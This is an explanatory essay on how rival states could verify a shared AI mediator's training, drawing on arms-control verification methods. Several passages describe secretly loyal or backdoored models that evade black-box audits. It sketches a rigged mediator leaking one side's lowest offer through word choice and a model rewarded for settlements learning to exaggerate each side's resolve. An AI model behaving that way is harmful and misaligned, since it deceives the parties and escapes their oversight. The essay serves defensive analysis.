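# How opposing parties can verify the training of a shared AI mediator

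## The shared mediator and what each side needs to know

A mediator helps two sides settle a dispute by talking to them, often separately, carrying proposals between them and suggesting terms, which either side may refuse. An arbitrator instead hears the case and issues a decision that binds both. Language models can now read thousands of pages of claims, question each side in private and draft terms, so researchers and institutions have begun to design AI systems for both jobs. A disputant offered such a system will naturally worry that somebody trained it to favour the other side.

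Suppose two states, A and B, are in dispute over a river. A controls a dam upstream, and B depends on the water A lets through. Neither will accept the other's officials as go-betweens, and they cannot agree on a third country. They decide instead to take a language model that anyone can download, train it further for their dispute, and let it mediate. Because the model only mediates, B can reject a proposal it dislikes, which limits the damage a rigged mediator could do. A rigged mediator could still do plenty of damage, because its output determines which compromises the two sides consider and what each hears about the other's patience. Each side will also tell the mediator the lowest offer it would accept, which is what the opponent would most like to know.

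### From a published model to a mediator

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Nearly everything distinctive about the model's behaviour comes from the weights, which developers set in stages. Pretraining starts with random weights and adjusts them over an enormous body of text until the model predicts the next fragment of text well. The developer may then add other general training to produce the base model that A and B download. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further on a much smaller collection of text chosen for one task. Here, that collection might include records of past water negotiations and examples of good mediation.

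In each training step, the computer takes a small batch of examples, measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. A and B plan 10,000 such steps. Some details, such as the order of the examples, depend on random seeds, the starting values of the computer's random-number generator, so whoever chooses the seeds also determines those details.

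Nobody can check a model's weights for bias by reading them as a lawyer reads a contract, because they contain no written instruction such as "favour B". *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, contrasts this with ordinary software, where developers write explicit instructions, and explains that poisoned training examples can bias a model without leaving an obvious trace in the finished system. Weights are also stored as a file, which anyone with access can quickly copy, alter or swap.

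A cryptographic hash function can reveal whether a file has been swapped, and it takes little computation. It turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, commonly 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one digit of one weight gives a completely different one, and for the standard functions nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a fingerprint. So if A sends B the fingerprint of a data file in January and the file itself in June, B can recompute the fingerprint and check that A changed nothing in between. Cryptographers call the January message a hash commitment. If the file is short enough to guess, A first adds some random characters so that B can't identify it by trying candidates until one matches. A commitment shows whether a file has changed, but not whether the model or data in it is biased.

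### Where favouritism can enter

Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from secret or unauthorized modification, and they apply the term to the weights, the training data and the machinery that trains and runs the model. A and B have to worry about somewhat more than that, because favouritism can also come in through the front door with both signatures on it. Following the mediator's life from start to finish:

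- The base model may lean before A and B touch it, because its developer's text came mostly from one side's press or because somebody tampered with it. Researchers have measured national leanings in published models.
- The training specification, the document that fixes the base model, data, code, settings, seeds and intended behaviour, may contain a tilted clause. An instruction to respect "established use" helps whichever state built its canals first.
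- The fine-tuning data may tilt. If upstream states do well in most of the example settlements, the model will tend to propose settlements of that kind.
- The operator of the training run may add steps, skip steps or substitute other data for the agreed data.
- After training, somebody may replace the finished weights with different ones.
- At the time of use, the mediator receives written instructions along with the parties' statements, and one added sentence there can tilt an otherwise honest model.

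Some of these faults, including a political lean, can arise without anyone planning them. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of AI answers on 20 contested American issues. They found that the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval on average from the liberal side, while Grok's did not. Harvard's Belfer Center raises the possibility that large technology firms may inadvertently build their corporate interests into mediation tools.

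A model has a secret loyalty, by contrast, when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this, as Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines the term. Such loyalties vary in what triggers them and how much they cover. A mediator with a narrow loyalty might behave impeccably until a proposal names one particular reservoir, and then reduce B's share by a fixed amount. A mediator with a broad loyalty would use its own judgment in every session about what helps A. Kwon and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that people can already train secret loyalties into openly published models in a form that black-box auditing, which relies on questioning the model, does not detect. The beneficiary could also be a third party, such as a state that buys electricity from A's dam.

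Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic ideological bias as the least worrying kind of subversion, since standard evaluations find it fairly easily. This is only limited reassurance for A and B, because a political lean shows up across thousands of questions, while a tilt of two units of water in a hundred, in a single negotiation, could pass for an ordinary judgment call. An accidental lean is at least not deliberately hidden, but somebody may have designed a secretly loyal model to pass the testers' tests.

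A and B must each check the mediator, and each is also under suspicion. Each helped write the specification and supplied data, so each had the opportunity to cheat, and each has a motive to misreport what it finds. If A's engineers test the mediator and report no problems, B learns only that A is satisfied. If B's intelligence service examines the weights and reports a flaw, A cannot tell whether the flaw is real or the report is a bargaining move. The problem continues after training, because a government that dislikes a proposal has a reason to allege bias, and the other government then needs a way to rebut the charge. Both governments must therefore be able to accept the same evidence about the same weights, and neither can have been in a position to forge it. Separate certificates for each government would not be enough, even if both were truthful, unless the governments could confirm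 that the certificates described the same file.

### What "neutral" could mean

Even with perfect evidence about the training, A and B would still need a standard for judging the mediator. One candidate is that it should treat the parties the same when their identities are exchanged. In the swap test, testers give the mediator the same dispute twice, the second time with the parties' names exchanged, and compare the outcomes. If the upstream state does better when it is called A, the name is affecting the outcome when it should not.

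A second candidate is "maximum equal approval," which Stray (2025) proposes in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. Under this definition, the best answer is the one that as many people as possible on each side would call fair to their view, with the same percentage approving on both sides. Stray rejects the idea that a neutral system should leave people's opinions unchanged, because a model trained to do that would withhold good arguments, or even lie, to keep people from changing their minds. That standard also wouldn't work for a mediator, whose job is to move the parties.

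Stray and colleagues later made this precise. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, let $s_1(x,y)$ and $s_2(x,y)$ be the approval of the two groups. An answer belongs to the Pareto frontier $\mathcal{P}(x)$ if no other answer would raise one group's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is then

$$y^*_x = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} |s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y)|.$$

Without the restriction to the frontier, an answer that both groups detested equally would count as perfectly neutral. In the test, 7,434 Americans gave 208,152 ratings. The answers that most often came closest to the ideal had one short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged the tradeoffs. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% below their approval of answers that took their own side.

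That result is encouraging for describing a dispute, but dividing a resource is harder. A description can include A's case without taking anything away from B's, but a unit of water can go to only one of them. Governments, unlike survey participants, also have a reason to withhold approval, because a mediator that aims for equal approval will give more to whichever side complains more.

Under the remaining candidate definition, the mediator counts as neutral if its proposals follow a rule that A and B have agreed on and written down, such as division by population.

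These standards can conflict. Suppose the river yields 100 units of water a year, and A has 3 million people while B has 7 million. Suppose also that receiving x units would satisfy x percent of A's citizens, but x + 20 percent of B's.

| Division | Units to A | Units to B | Approval in A | Approval in B | Swap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | 50 | 50 | 50% | 70% | passes |
| By population | 30 | 70 | 30% | 90% | passes |
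| Equal approval | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% | fails |

The equal-approval division fails the swap test because the citizens' demanding attitudes move with their state's name. If only the names are exchanged, and the geography and populations stay the same, the upstream state of 3 million people gets 40 units instead of 60. A might object that its citizens' attitudes are facts of the case and should stay fixed, as the populations do. If they stay fixed, the division passes. The swap test therefore has no definite result until the parties agree which features count as identity and which as circumstance. It is also weak by itself, because a rule that gives 90 units to "the upstream state" passes even though the upstream state on this river is always A.

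Suppose the mediator proposes 30 units for A. This favours nobody under the population rule, but it gives A 20 units fewer than equal halves would and 30 fewer than equal approval would. Favouritism therefore has to be defined against an agreed standard. A mediator shows favouritism if it systematically produces better outcomes for one party than that standard allows. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that developers should aim for approximations, since neutrality comes in degrees. A and B can accept this argument and still proceed, but they need to agree on one standard and have a way to measure departures from it.

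### Whether a mediator must be neutral at all

Many diplomats take it for granted that a mediator should have no stake in the outcome. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argued that for one important part of the job this is wrong. The part in question is warning one side that the other will fight unless it gets a concession. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent Argentina's generals the message that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The message was true and they did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Russia was warning Slobodan Milosevic to take a NATO ground attack seriously, and Milosevic accepted NATO's proposals. Kydd's explanation is that Haig sympathised with Britain and would have said the same thing if Britain had been bluffing, while Russia leaned towards Serbia and had no such motive. (Kydd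 notes a rival account on which Russia had by then stopped siding with Milosevic.)

The surprising part of the argument is that a mediator who sides with nobody and only wants peace has a reason to lie. In the river example, A is satisfied with the present arrangement and must decide how much water to offer B, which will either accept or start a conflict. A does not know how much a conflict would hurt B. Suppose the mediator has imperfect information suggesting that B would probably back down. If she says so, A offers less, and B might fight after all. If she says that B is determined, A offers more and the risk of conflict falls. A can work out that she has this incentive, so it stops believing her even when she is telling the truth.

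Kydd's illustrative values give a sense of how tempted a mediator would be to lie. A keeps 60% of the water under the present arrangement and has a 40% chance of winning a conflict. B's cost of fighting is anywhere between zero and 40% of the river's value, conflict would cost A and the mediator 30% each, and the mediator's information is wrong 40% of the time. Kydd's formulas imply that after an honest report of B's weakness, A offers B 50% of the water and the probability of conflict is 20%. After a false report of B's resolve, A offers 58% and the probability drops to about 3%. To report honestly despite that reduction, the mediator must want A to keep more water at least 0.78 times as strongly as A does. But if she wants it more than about 1.38 times as strongly, she would hide B's resolve to spare A a concession.

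Salamanca (2023), in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, traces the result to Kydd's assumption that the mediator decides what to say as she goes along and cannot bind herself to honesty. In Salamanca's model, the mediator commits beforehand to a plan that both sides know. For each thing the informed party might confide, the plan sets the probability of making each recommendation to the other party. The plan may deliberately blur the information, because people confide more readily when the mediator will not pass everything on. This commitment makes the mediator trustworthy, and for most parameter values it does not matter which side the plan favours. It does matter when the conflict of interest is large but misrepresentation is unlikely. A plan that favours the uninformed party then works, while one that favours the informed party fails because it serves that party best by conveying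 nothing.

Kydd considered models of this family but set them aside because the mediator in them is "really an automaton". To get the parties to tell the truth, it must sometimes allow a conflict that it has the information to prevent, and no statesman who wants peace would stick to that. An AI mediator with fixed weights is an automaton, or close to one. If A and B can verify which weights are running and what training produced them, they have something close to Salamanca's binding plan, although people can't read weights the way they can read a plan. Without that verification, Kydd's objection applies again, because A and B can't be sure the mediator will stick to the plan.

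The problem can also return through training. If fine-tuning rewards the model for the number of settlements it reaches, the model has the same incentive as Kydd's peacemaker and may learn to exaggerate each state's resolve to the other. It would pass a swap test because it would favour neither state, but neither could rely on what it said.

*When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) examines where the mediator's information comes from. If it comes only from the disputants, they have the same reason to bluff to the mediator as to each other. Fey and Ramsay prove that such a mediator, whatever its bias or procedure, cannot reach any outcome that the parties could not have reached by talking directly. The proof covers secrets about a party's own costs or resolve, in disputes where either side can always fall back on fighting. Salamanca's setting differs because the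 secret there affects what the other side ought to want. Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed disputes from 1937 to 1985 and found no significant effect from mediators who lacked independent knowledge. For A and B, this suggests that a mediator with its own river measurements would be more useful than one that only carries messages.

The wider evidence on mediator bias is mixed. Kydd cites work by Patrick Regan in which neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones. But in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd (2006) reached a nearly opposite conclusion about a different task, building trust between the parties. He found that mediators who lean to one side or care only about cooperation are ineffective at this, although wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for a limited bias. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question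 of Bias*, argues from qualitative evidence that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. Part of the disagreement is verbal because, as Salamanca points out, the competing models define bias differently.

Kydd's case for biased mediators assumes that everybody knows about the bias. A believes the friendly mediator because A knows where she stands; without that knowledge, A cannot tell a friend's warning from an opponent's trick. A also needs that knowledge to judge the terms she proposes. If A knows that her proposals favour B by five units, it can subtract five, demand something in return or refuse to take part, instead of signing them unaware. Kwon and colleagues make the same distinction between known and hidden bias for AI systems generally. Governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with a loyalty that the developer has written into its public account of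 how the model should behave, but a secret loyalty is designed to escape all of them. Stray and colleagues allow that an AI system could be broadly trusted while openly holding a particular view, as human mediators with known ties to a conflict can be. A and B therefore each need to know whether the mediator departs from the standard they signed in any way that has not been disclosed to them.

### AI in dispute resolution so far

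The most developed system in use is the AI Arbitrator for construction disputes, offered by the American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers arbitrations. *International Arbitration* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the service. It takes only low-value disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide on documents, without live witnesses or complex questions of fact or law. Both parties must agree to use it; otherwise the case goes to a human arbitrator. The system summarises the claims, lets the parties comment on the summary, assesses the evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the binding award. The association projected that a typical case would take 30 to 45 days, down from 60 to 75. In February 2026 it planned to extend the service to other industries and larger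 claims within the year.

The American Arbitration Association built the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, and trained it on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and expert-labelled examples. Construction lawyers and arbitrators from the association's panel tested the system, and the association's AI Governance Committee supervises it. According to the association's *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future*, staff also compare its outcomes with those of experienced human arbitrators. The association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026) adds that the system analyses only the materials submitted in the case, and that the association evaluates it for reliability and bias.

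One institution chose the data, had the model trained, tested it and now monitors it, and the parties accept the result because they trust the institution. This is probably reasonable for a builder and a client with a modest claim, because the association has no stake in which of them wins, it has handled disputes for nearly a century, and a person is responsible for the award. States A and B have no institution that they both trust that much, or they would have asked it to mediate.

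Professional peace mediators are more cautious. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop of more than 45 mediators and technology experts, held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the Doha Forum. The report supports a role for AI in translating, pulling together fragmented information, exploring scenarios and monitoring agreements, with human mediators in control throughout. Participants were most concerned about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. The report recommends evaluations designed for mediation and, as a first project, a narrow pilot of a scenario-simulation tool. A and B intend their AI system to mediate in its own right, which goes well beyond anything the report endorses.

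The closest thing to their plan is a set of design proposals by the research organisation Forethought. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a neutral mediating system that takes in private information from all parties without leaking it and searches for deals that each of them will like. A trusted third party would run it, or cryptography and transparent code would replace that party where the stakes are higher. In a companion sketch, "verifiably neutral" AI adjudicators settle contract disputes, with human appeal available. Forethought says that the full version needs a level of fairness and neutrality that "isn't attainable today", and that the security required for high-stakes negotiation does not exist yet either. Even with a neutral system, parties would sometimes gain by misrepresenting their position to it. Forethought advises starting small, for instance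 by running an automated arbitrator alongside a human one whose decision is binding, or by letting AI negotiate an office's thermostat setting.

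## How rival states have trusted shared inspection equipment

The American and Soviet governments accused each other of cheating for decades but still agreed on instruments for checking each other's weapons. Both had to accept a reading from the same device, and each had reason to suspect that the other had tampered with it while unsupervised. A and B face a similar difficulty with a shared mediator.

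In arms control, the state under inspection is called the host and the visiting state is called the inspector. Suppose the inspector wants to use a radiation detector to confirm that a closed container holds a nuclear warhead. If the inspector brings the detector, the host will worry that it secretly records the full radiation spectrum, which could reveal the warhead's design. If the host supplies the detector, the inspector will worry that it is rigged to indicate a warhead whatever the container holds. The host therefore needs assurance that the equipment is safe and leaks nothing, which is called certification, and the inspector needs assurance that its readings are accurate, which is called authentication.

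Satisfying either side alone is manageable. The inspector could take the detector home for a month and examine every part. But the inspector's engineers could also have added something during that month, so the host would then want a month to examine it, after which the inspector would have to start again.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies to AI an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare. They argue that the access that shows a state is complying can also show an adversary where it is weak. A and B face a form of this problem because each is both host and inspector. Each wants truthful tests of the mediator, but neither wants those tests to reveal its confidential river data to the other.

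### Data that the host can read but not forge

One of the earliest solutions came from seismology. An inspector checking a limit on underground nuclear tests wants seismometers inside the host country, running unattended for months. The host could feed such a station false data that shows no explosion. The host, in turn, fears that the station transmits something besides ground motion. Encrypting the data would protect the inspector but worsen the host's fear, because the host could not read the data leaving its territory.

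Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) describes the National Seismic Station, which the American weapons laboratory designed so that the host country could read the data but not alter it undetected. The station sends its data unencrypted, so the host can read it immediately. It attaches an authentication word to each one-second block, a number computed from the block and a secret key. If the host alters the block, the word no longer matches the data, and the host can't compute a new one without the key. The circuits that hold the keys are in the borehole next to the seismometers, behind a shield against probing. If anyone tries to raise the assembly, it destroys its keys.

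Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, worked out the theory. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), Simmons explains a version with two keys. The sensor encrypts with a secret key, and the host receives in advance a second key that can only decrypt. The host can therefore check each message before letting it out. In his example a message consists of 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeros, and the sensor encrypts all 64 bits together. If the host invents an encrypted message, the chance that it decrypts to something ending in 16 zeros is 1 in $2^{16}$, or 65,536. (A host with the decryption key can try guesses in private, so a working system needs many more than 16 redundant bits.)

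The inspector could still fabricate evidence of an explosion that never happened, because it built the sensor and may have kept the secret key. A host accused on the basis of such data could correctly reply that the accuser was able to forge it, a problem that matters a good deal to A and B. Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) solves this by chaining two or more authentication channels, one from each participant. Each participant needs to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can produce an undetectable forgery unless all of them collude, no data is secret from anyone, and an outside arbiter can be logically persuaded that the data is authentic. Monitoring stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty now sign their data digitally, and the international data centre does not use data with a failed signature to detect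 events.

Simmons assumes, however, that the sensor works and that deception is possible only when the data is handled afterwards. The same limit would apply to a log of the mediator's training. If both states' equipment signed the log, neither could alter it later, but the signatures would not show that the log was accurate when it was signed.

### Messages hidden in a signature

Simmons also found a way for the inspecting side to cheat the host. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a scheme the United States was considering in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet side needed messages with signatures that it could verify and the Americans could not forge. Simmons discovered that such signatures could carry a second, undetectable message. Ten hidden bits would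 be enough to identify any one of the 1,000 silos, and a Soviet planner who knew which silos were empty could leave them off the target list.

The simplest version hides one bit in a message. The sensor has two secret encryption keys, although the host believes it has only one, and it uses the first to send 0 and the second to send 1. A message encrypted with either key decrypts to the same text, so the host decrypts it, sees exactly the agreed data and lets the message through. The recipient, who knows both keys, encrypts the text again with each to see which one the sensor used.

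A signature scheme by Taher ElGamal has room for much more. The signer publishes a prime number $p$, a base $w$ and the value $k = w^u \bmod p$, while keeping $u$ secret. To sign a message $m$, the signer picks a random number $r$, computes $x = w^r \bmod p$ and finds a $y$ such that

$$m \equiv ux + ry \pmod{p-1}.$$

Anyone can check the signature $(x, y)$ by confirming that $k^x x^y \equiv w^m \pmod p$. Only the signer sees $r$, and the signature passes this check whatever the value of $r$. A dishonest signer can therefore use a secret message as $r$, and an accomplice who knows $u$ can recover the message by solving for $r$.

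As an example with small numbers, suppose $p = 23$, $w = 5$ and $u = 3$, so that $k = 10$. The signer openly signs the message 8 and hides the number 9 by setting $r = 9$, which gives $x = 11$ and $y = 7$. The host computes $10^{11} \times 11^7$ and $5^8$, finds that both leave remainder 16 when divided by 23, and accepts the signature, which is valid. The accomplice solves $8 \equiv 3 \times 11 + 7r \pmod{22}$ and recovers 9. With realistic numbers, the hidden message can be as long as the open one.

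It is less clear how serious the danger was in practice. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the National Security Agency accepted that the channel worked in theory but thought it easy to prevent. The post also reports a reader's doubts about Simmons's account of the missile negotiations, though the mathematics does not depend on that history.

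Any choice that one party makes freely and nobody else can check may carry a message. One remedy is for both sides to contribute to each random number, so that neither controls it. A and B should choose the training run's random seeds this way, because a state that picked them alone could try thousands in private and keep the one whose finished model favoured it most. The mediator's prose is harder to control. A rigged mediator that has been given B's lowest offer could leak it to A one bit at a time by writing "propose" for 0 and "suggest" for 1 in documents that B reads and approves.

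### Measuring each other's explosions

Two governments can also agree that a reading is genuine but disagree about what it means. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from distant seismic stations, using a formula based mainly on tests in Nevada. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so an equal explosion in Kazakhstan produces a stronger signal, and the formula overestimates its size. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska.

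In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific reviewers unanimously accepted that the yield estimates needed a correction, but recommended one about half as large as the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine argue that this was the main reason American officials accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations throughout the 1980s, although the Soviet results were within the scatter expected from tests at or below the limit. Some officials also misstated the uncertainty, telling Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might well have been 300. A 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring that low.

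The Reagan administration wanted a method called CORRTEX instead. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device. The shock wave crushes the cable from the explosion outward, and the rate at which the cable shortens gives the size of the explosion. CORRTEX also has weaknesses. For an explosion near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance between the cable and the device changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

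The two governments decided to try both methods on both sides' explosions. Weapons scientists from the rival laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, then worked at each other's test sites in Nevada and Kazakhstan in 1988, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The center's *JVE at Nevada Test Site* reports that American crews loaded 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment onto a transport aircraft bound for the Soviet site. Each side tested both methods, and they shared the data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

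The Nevada explosion of 17 August 1988 embarrassed the Americans because CORRTEX, their preferred method, measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency reported that Soviet seismic stations, which the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, measured 140 kilotons, within the limit. The two results were compatible because the US administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a reading of 160 kilotons could mean a true yield anywhere from about 123 to 208 kilotons. Neither government treated the test as a violation.

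The experiment made ratification possible in 1990, under a new protocol that divides control between the two sides. The visiting side's staff install and run their own instruments and are responsible for keeping them working. The host has exclusive control of the explosion and does not have to delay it if the visitors' equipment fails. If the test layout is unusual, the visitors can demand a second, standard explosion as a reference. The treaty therefore lets each state measure the same event with its own instruments, so the two don't have to trust a shared one.

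The seismic dispute suggests that A and B should decide how large a gap in a swap test counts as favouritism before they test the mediator. Otherwise, the state that dislikes the result will find a reason to choose a stricter or looser threshold. Engineers cannot settle the threshold for them. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year while Washington asked for seven, and that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate. The choice of method may also be tactical. Van der Vink and Paine quote a former Pentagon official who said that some colleagues liked CORRTEX because it could not verify a complete test ban, which they hoped to delay.

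### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force since 2002, applied shared inspection to aerial photography. Members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with cameras and other sensors of agreed types. The treaty limits each sensor's resolution, to no finer than 30 centimetres for ordinary cameras, and allows only sensors that all members can buy.

Before an aircraft enters service, specialists from any member state can take part in certifying it, which includes flights over marked ground targets to confirm that the cameras capture no more detail than the treaty allows. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that the observed state may inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carries only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft for the visitors to use.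 The observed state's representatives fly along, and it can have a copy of the images. Other members can buy copies.

Because so much is shared, the observing state gains little by tampering with its cameras and runs a considerable risk of being caught. Some suspicion remained, however. In 2018 the United States at first refused to certify a new Russian aircraft with digital sensors, then reversed its decision. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

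Open Skies could share its data freely because every member was allowed to see it. Parts of the mediator problem are equally easy. For example, both states can download the published base model and run the same public tests on it. Inspecting warheads is harder because the inspector must reach a conclusion from data it is not allowed to see.

### A yes or a no from a secret measurement

An information barrier is a device that takes a secret measurement, compares it with an agreed criterion and displays only whether the object passed. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on the idea from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to confirm that containers held plutonium from dismantled weapons without letting its inspectors learn anything about weapon design.

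The barrier's gamma-ray and neutron detectors measure the closed container. Electronics inside a shielded cabinet then calculate whether plutonium is present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is low enough for weapons use, and whether the mass exceeds an agreed minimum. The cabinet shows a green or red light for each question, and the electronics discard the measurements. The minimum mass must be well below what a real weapon contains, or a green light would reveal secret information.

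Russian engineers at Sarov built one such system with American support and demonstrated it in 2009, seven years after the initiative had ended. No treaty has used it. An inspector who sees a green light can't tell whether it comes from a working barrier or from a box with a green bulb in it. The inspector can test the barrier on reference sources, some of which should pass and some fail, but a cheat could add a hidden switch that makes the device behave correctly during tests and always show green afterwards. A secretly loyal model that behaves well until it reads the name of one reservoir is hard to detect for the same reason.

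Britain and Norway took up the work in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons and is not allowed to acquire weapon-design information, so the UK-Norway Initiative had to find out whether inspectors from such a state could learn enough to be satisfied and no more. In a 2009 exercise the two countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and British specialists playing the inspectors. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the warhead's plutonium. Engineers from both countries designed a simple information barrier together, so each side knew what every component was for. Any part that was not in the drawings would be suspicious, but the two sides would still need to check whether a particular unit matched the drawings.

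Checking inspection equipment for tampering is hard with modern electronics. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Georg Becker and colleagues, 2013) showed that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of a few transistors, leaving the wiring and visible layout the same. The paper tested the method on a design for a random-number generator like the one in Intel's processors, and the weakened generator still passed its built-in self-test.

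For *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier around the 6502, the 1975 processor used in the Apple II. It has a few thousand transistors, and hobbyists have mapped all of them from photographs. Chip makers in the 1970s and 1980s also had no motive to sabotage a chip for warhead inspections, because they could hardly have known it would be used in one. Someone could still have swapped the chip later, but the inspector can compare it with others bought from unrelated dealers.

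### Choosing units at random

Designers of inspection equipment propose building several identical units and letting the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. The inspector has to examine a different unit from the one in use for two reasons. Nobody should trust a device that has been taken apart and reassembled, because the examiner could have altered it. And once an information barrier has measured a real warhead, the host will not let the inspector take it home, in case its memory retains some trace of the measurement.

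Suppose the host builds ten units and secretly alters one. The inspector randomly picks one to use and another to examine. The altered unit has a 10% chance of being used and a 10% chance of being examined. Otherwise it stays in storage and does no harm. If the inspector examines all nine units not in use, the altered one is nine times as likely to be examined as used.

Examining more units does not lower the 10% chance that the single altered unit is in use. It raises the host's risk of exposure from 10% to 90%. A host might prefer to alter more units, which makes success more likely if nobody looks and exposure more likely if somebody does. If the host alters $a$ of the ten and the inspector examines $e$, the chance that the inspector uses an altered unit and finds nothing wrong is

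$$\frac{a}{10} \times \frac{\binom{10-a}{e}}{\binom{9}{e}}.$$

The first factor is the chance that the unit in use is altered. The second is the chance that all the examined units are unaltered.

| Units examined | 1 altered | 2 altered | 5 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| 3 | 10% | 13% | 6% |
| 9 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

If the inspector examines only one unit, the host does best by altering five. If the inspector examines nine, altering more than one guarantees exposure. The inspector must ask for more than ten units to push the host's chance of success below 10%. These figures assume that an examination never misses an alteration. If examinations miss half of all alterations, the chance of catching a single altered unit by examining nine falls from 90% to 45%.

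Once a unit is selected, the parties have to prevent anyone from swapping it for another. Each side can put its own seal and lock on the storage container, so that neither can open it alone. Sandia developed an ultrasonic seal for spent nuclear fuel stored under water. A reading head sends a pulse into the seal and records the pattern of reflections, which differs from one seal to the next and is destroyed if the seal is removed. International inspectors also used film cameras that took about 7,000 pictures over three months, one every 20 minutes. A careful intruder could tamper with the equipment between pictures, which is one reason to combine cameras with seals.

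### Comparing warheads without learning about them

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Glaser, the cryptographer Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston, proposes a method that produces no secret measurement to hide. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that two warheads match.

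The inspector first picks a warhead at random from a deployed missile, assuming that the host would not arm its missiles with fakes. The inspector then compares each warhead the host presents for dismantlement with this reference warhead. A neutron source stands on one side of each object and an array of detectors on the other. The detectors need no electronics because they contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. Ordinarily, the pattern of bubbles would show the warhead's interior.

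To prevent that, the host secretly preloads each detector with bubbles. Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,000 bubbles per detector. The host preloads about 700 where it knows a genuine warhead will add about 300, and about 450 where it knows the warhead will add 550. After the measurement, every detector shows about 1,000, and the inspector sees a flat pattern that anyone could have predicted. The random variation reveals nothing either, as long as the preloads vary in the same way as real neutron counts.

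Suppose the object is a fake that lets through 450 neutrons at the first position instead of 300. The detector then shows about 1,150 instead of 1,000. Chance variation around 1,000 is about 32, its square root, so the excess of 150 is easy to notice.

The host could try to preload an array to match the fake. The inspector guards against this by randomly assigning the preloaded arrays to the objects. If the host prepares one array for the reference and another for the fake, there is a 50% chance that the inspector will swap them, making both patterns come out wrong. A cheating host has a $1/2^5$, or about 3%, chance of going undetected through five independent rounds. Two years later, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues built a working version and used it to distinguish arrangements of metal cubes. The scheme still depends on the reference warhead being genuine, which requires an unbroken chain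 of seals and custody from the missile to the laboratory.

### From instruments to weights

Much of this work is unnecessary for a file. A and B can each hold an exact copy of the mediator's weights, compute its fingerprint on their own machines and compare the results. They do not need to select one unit for use and another for examination, because each can examine the weights that will mediate. A fingerprint can also replace a seal for most purposes, because recomputing it shows whether the weights have changed, and it does not deteriorate with age. If the weights were secret, matching fingerprints would still show that two copies were identical while revealing practically nothing about their contents. Glaser, Barak and Goldston needed neutrons and preloaded bubble detectors to achieve roughly the same result.

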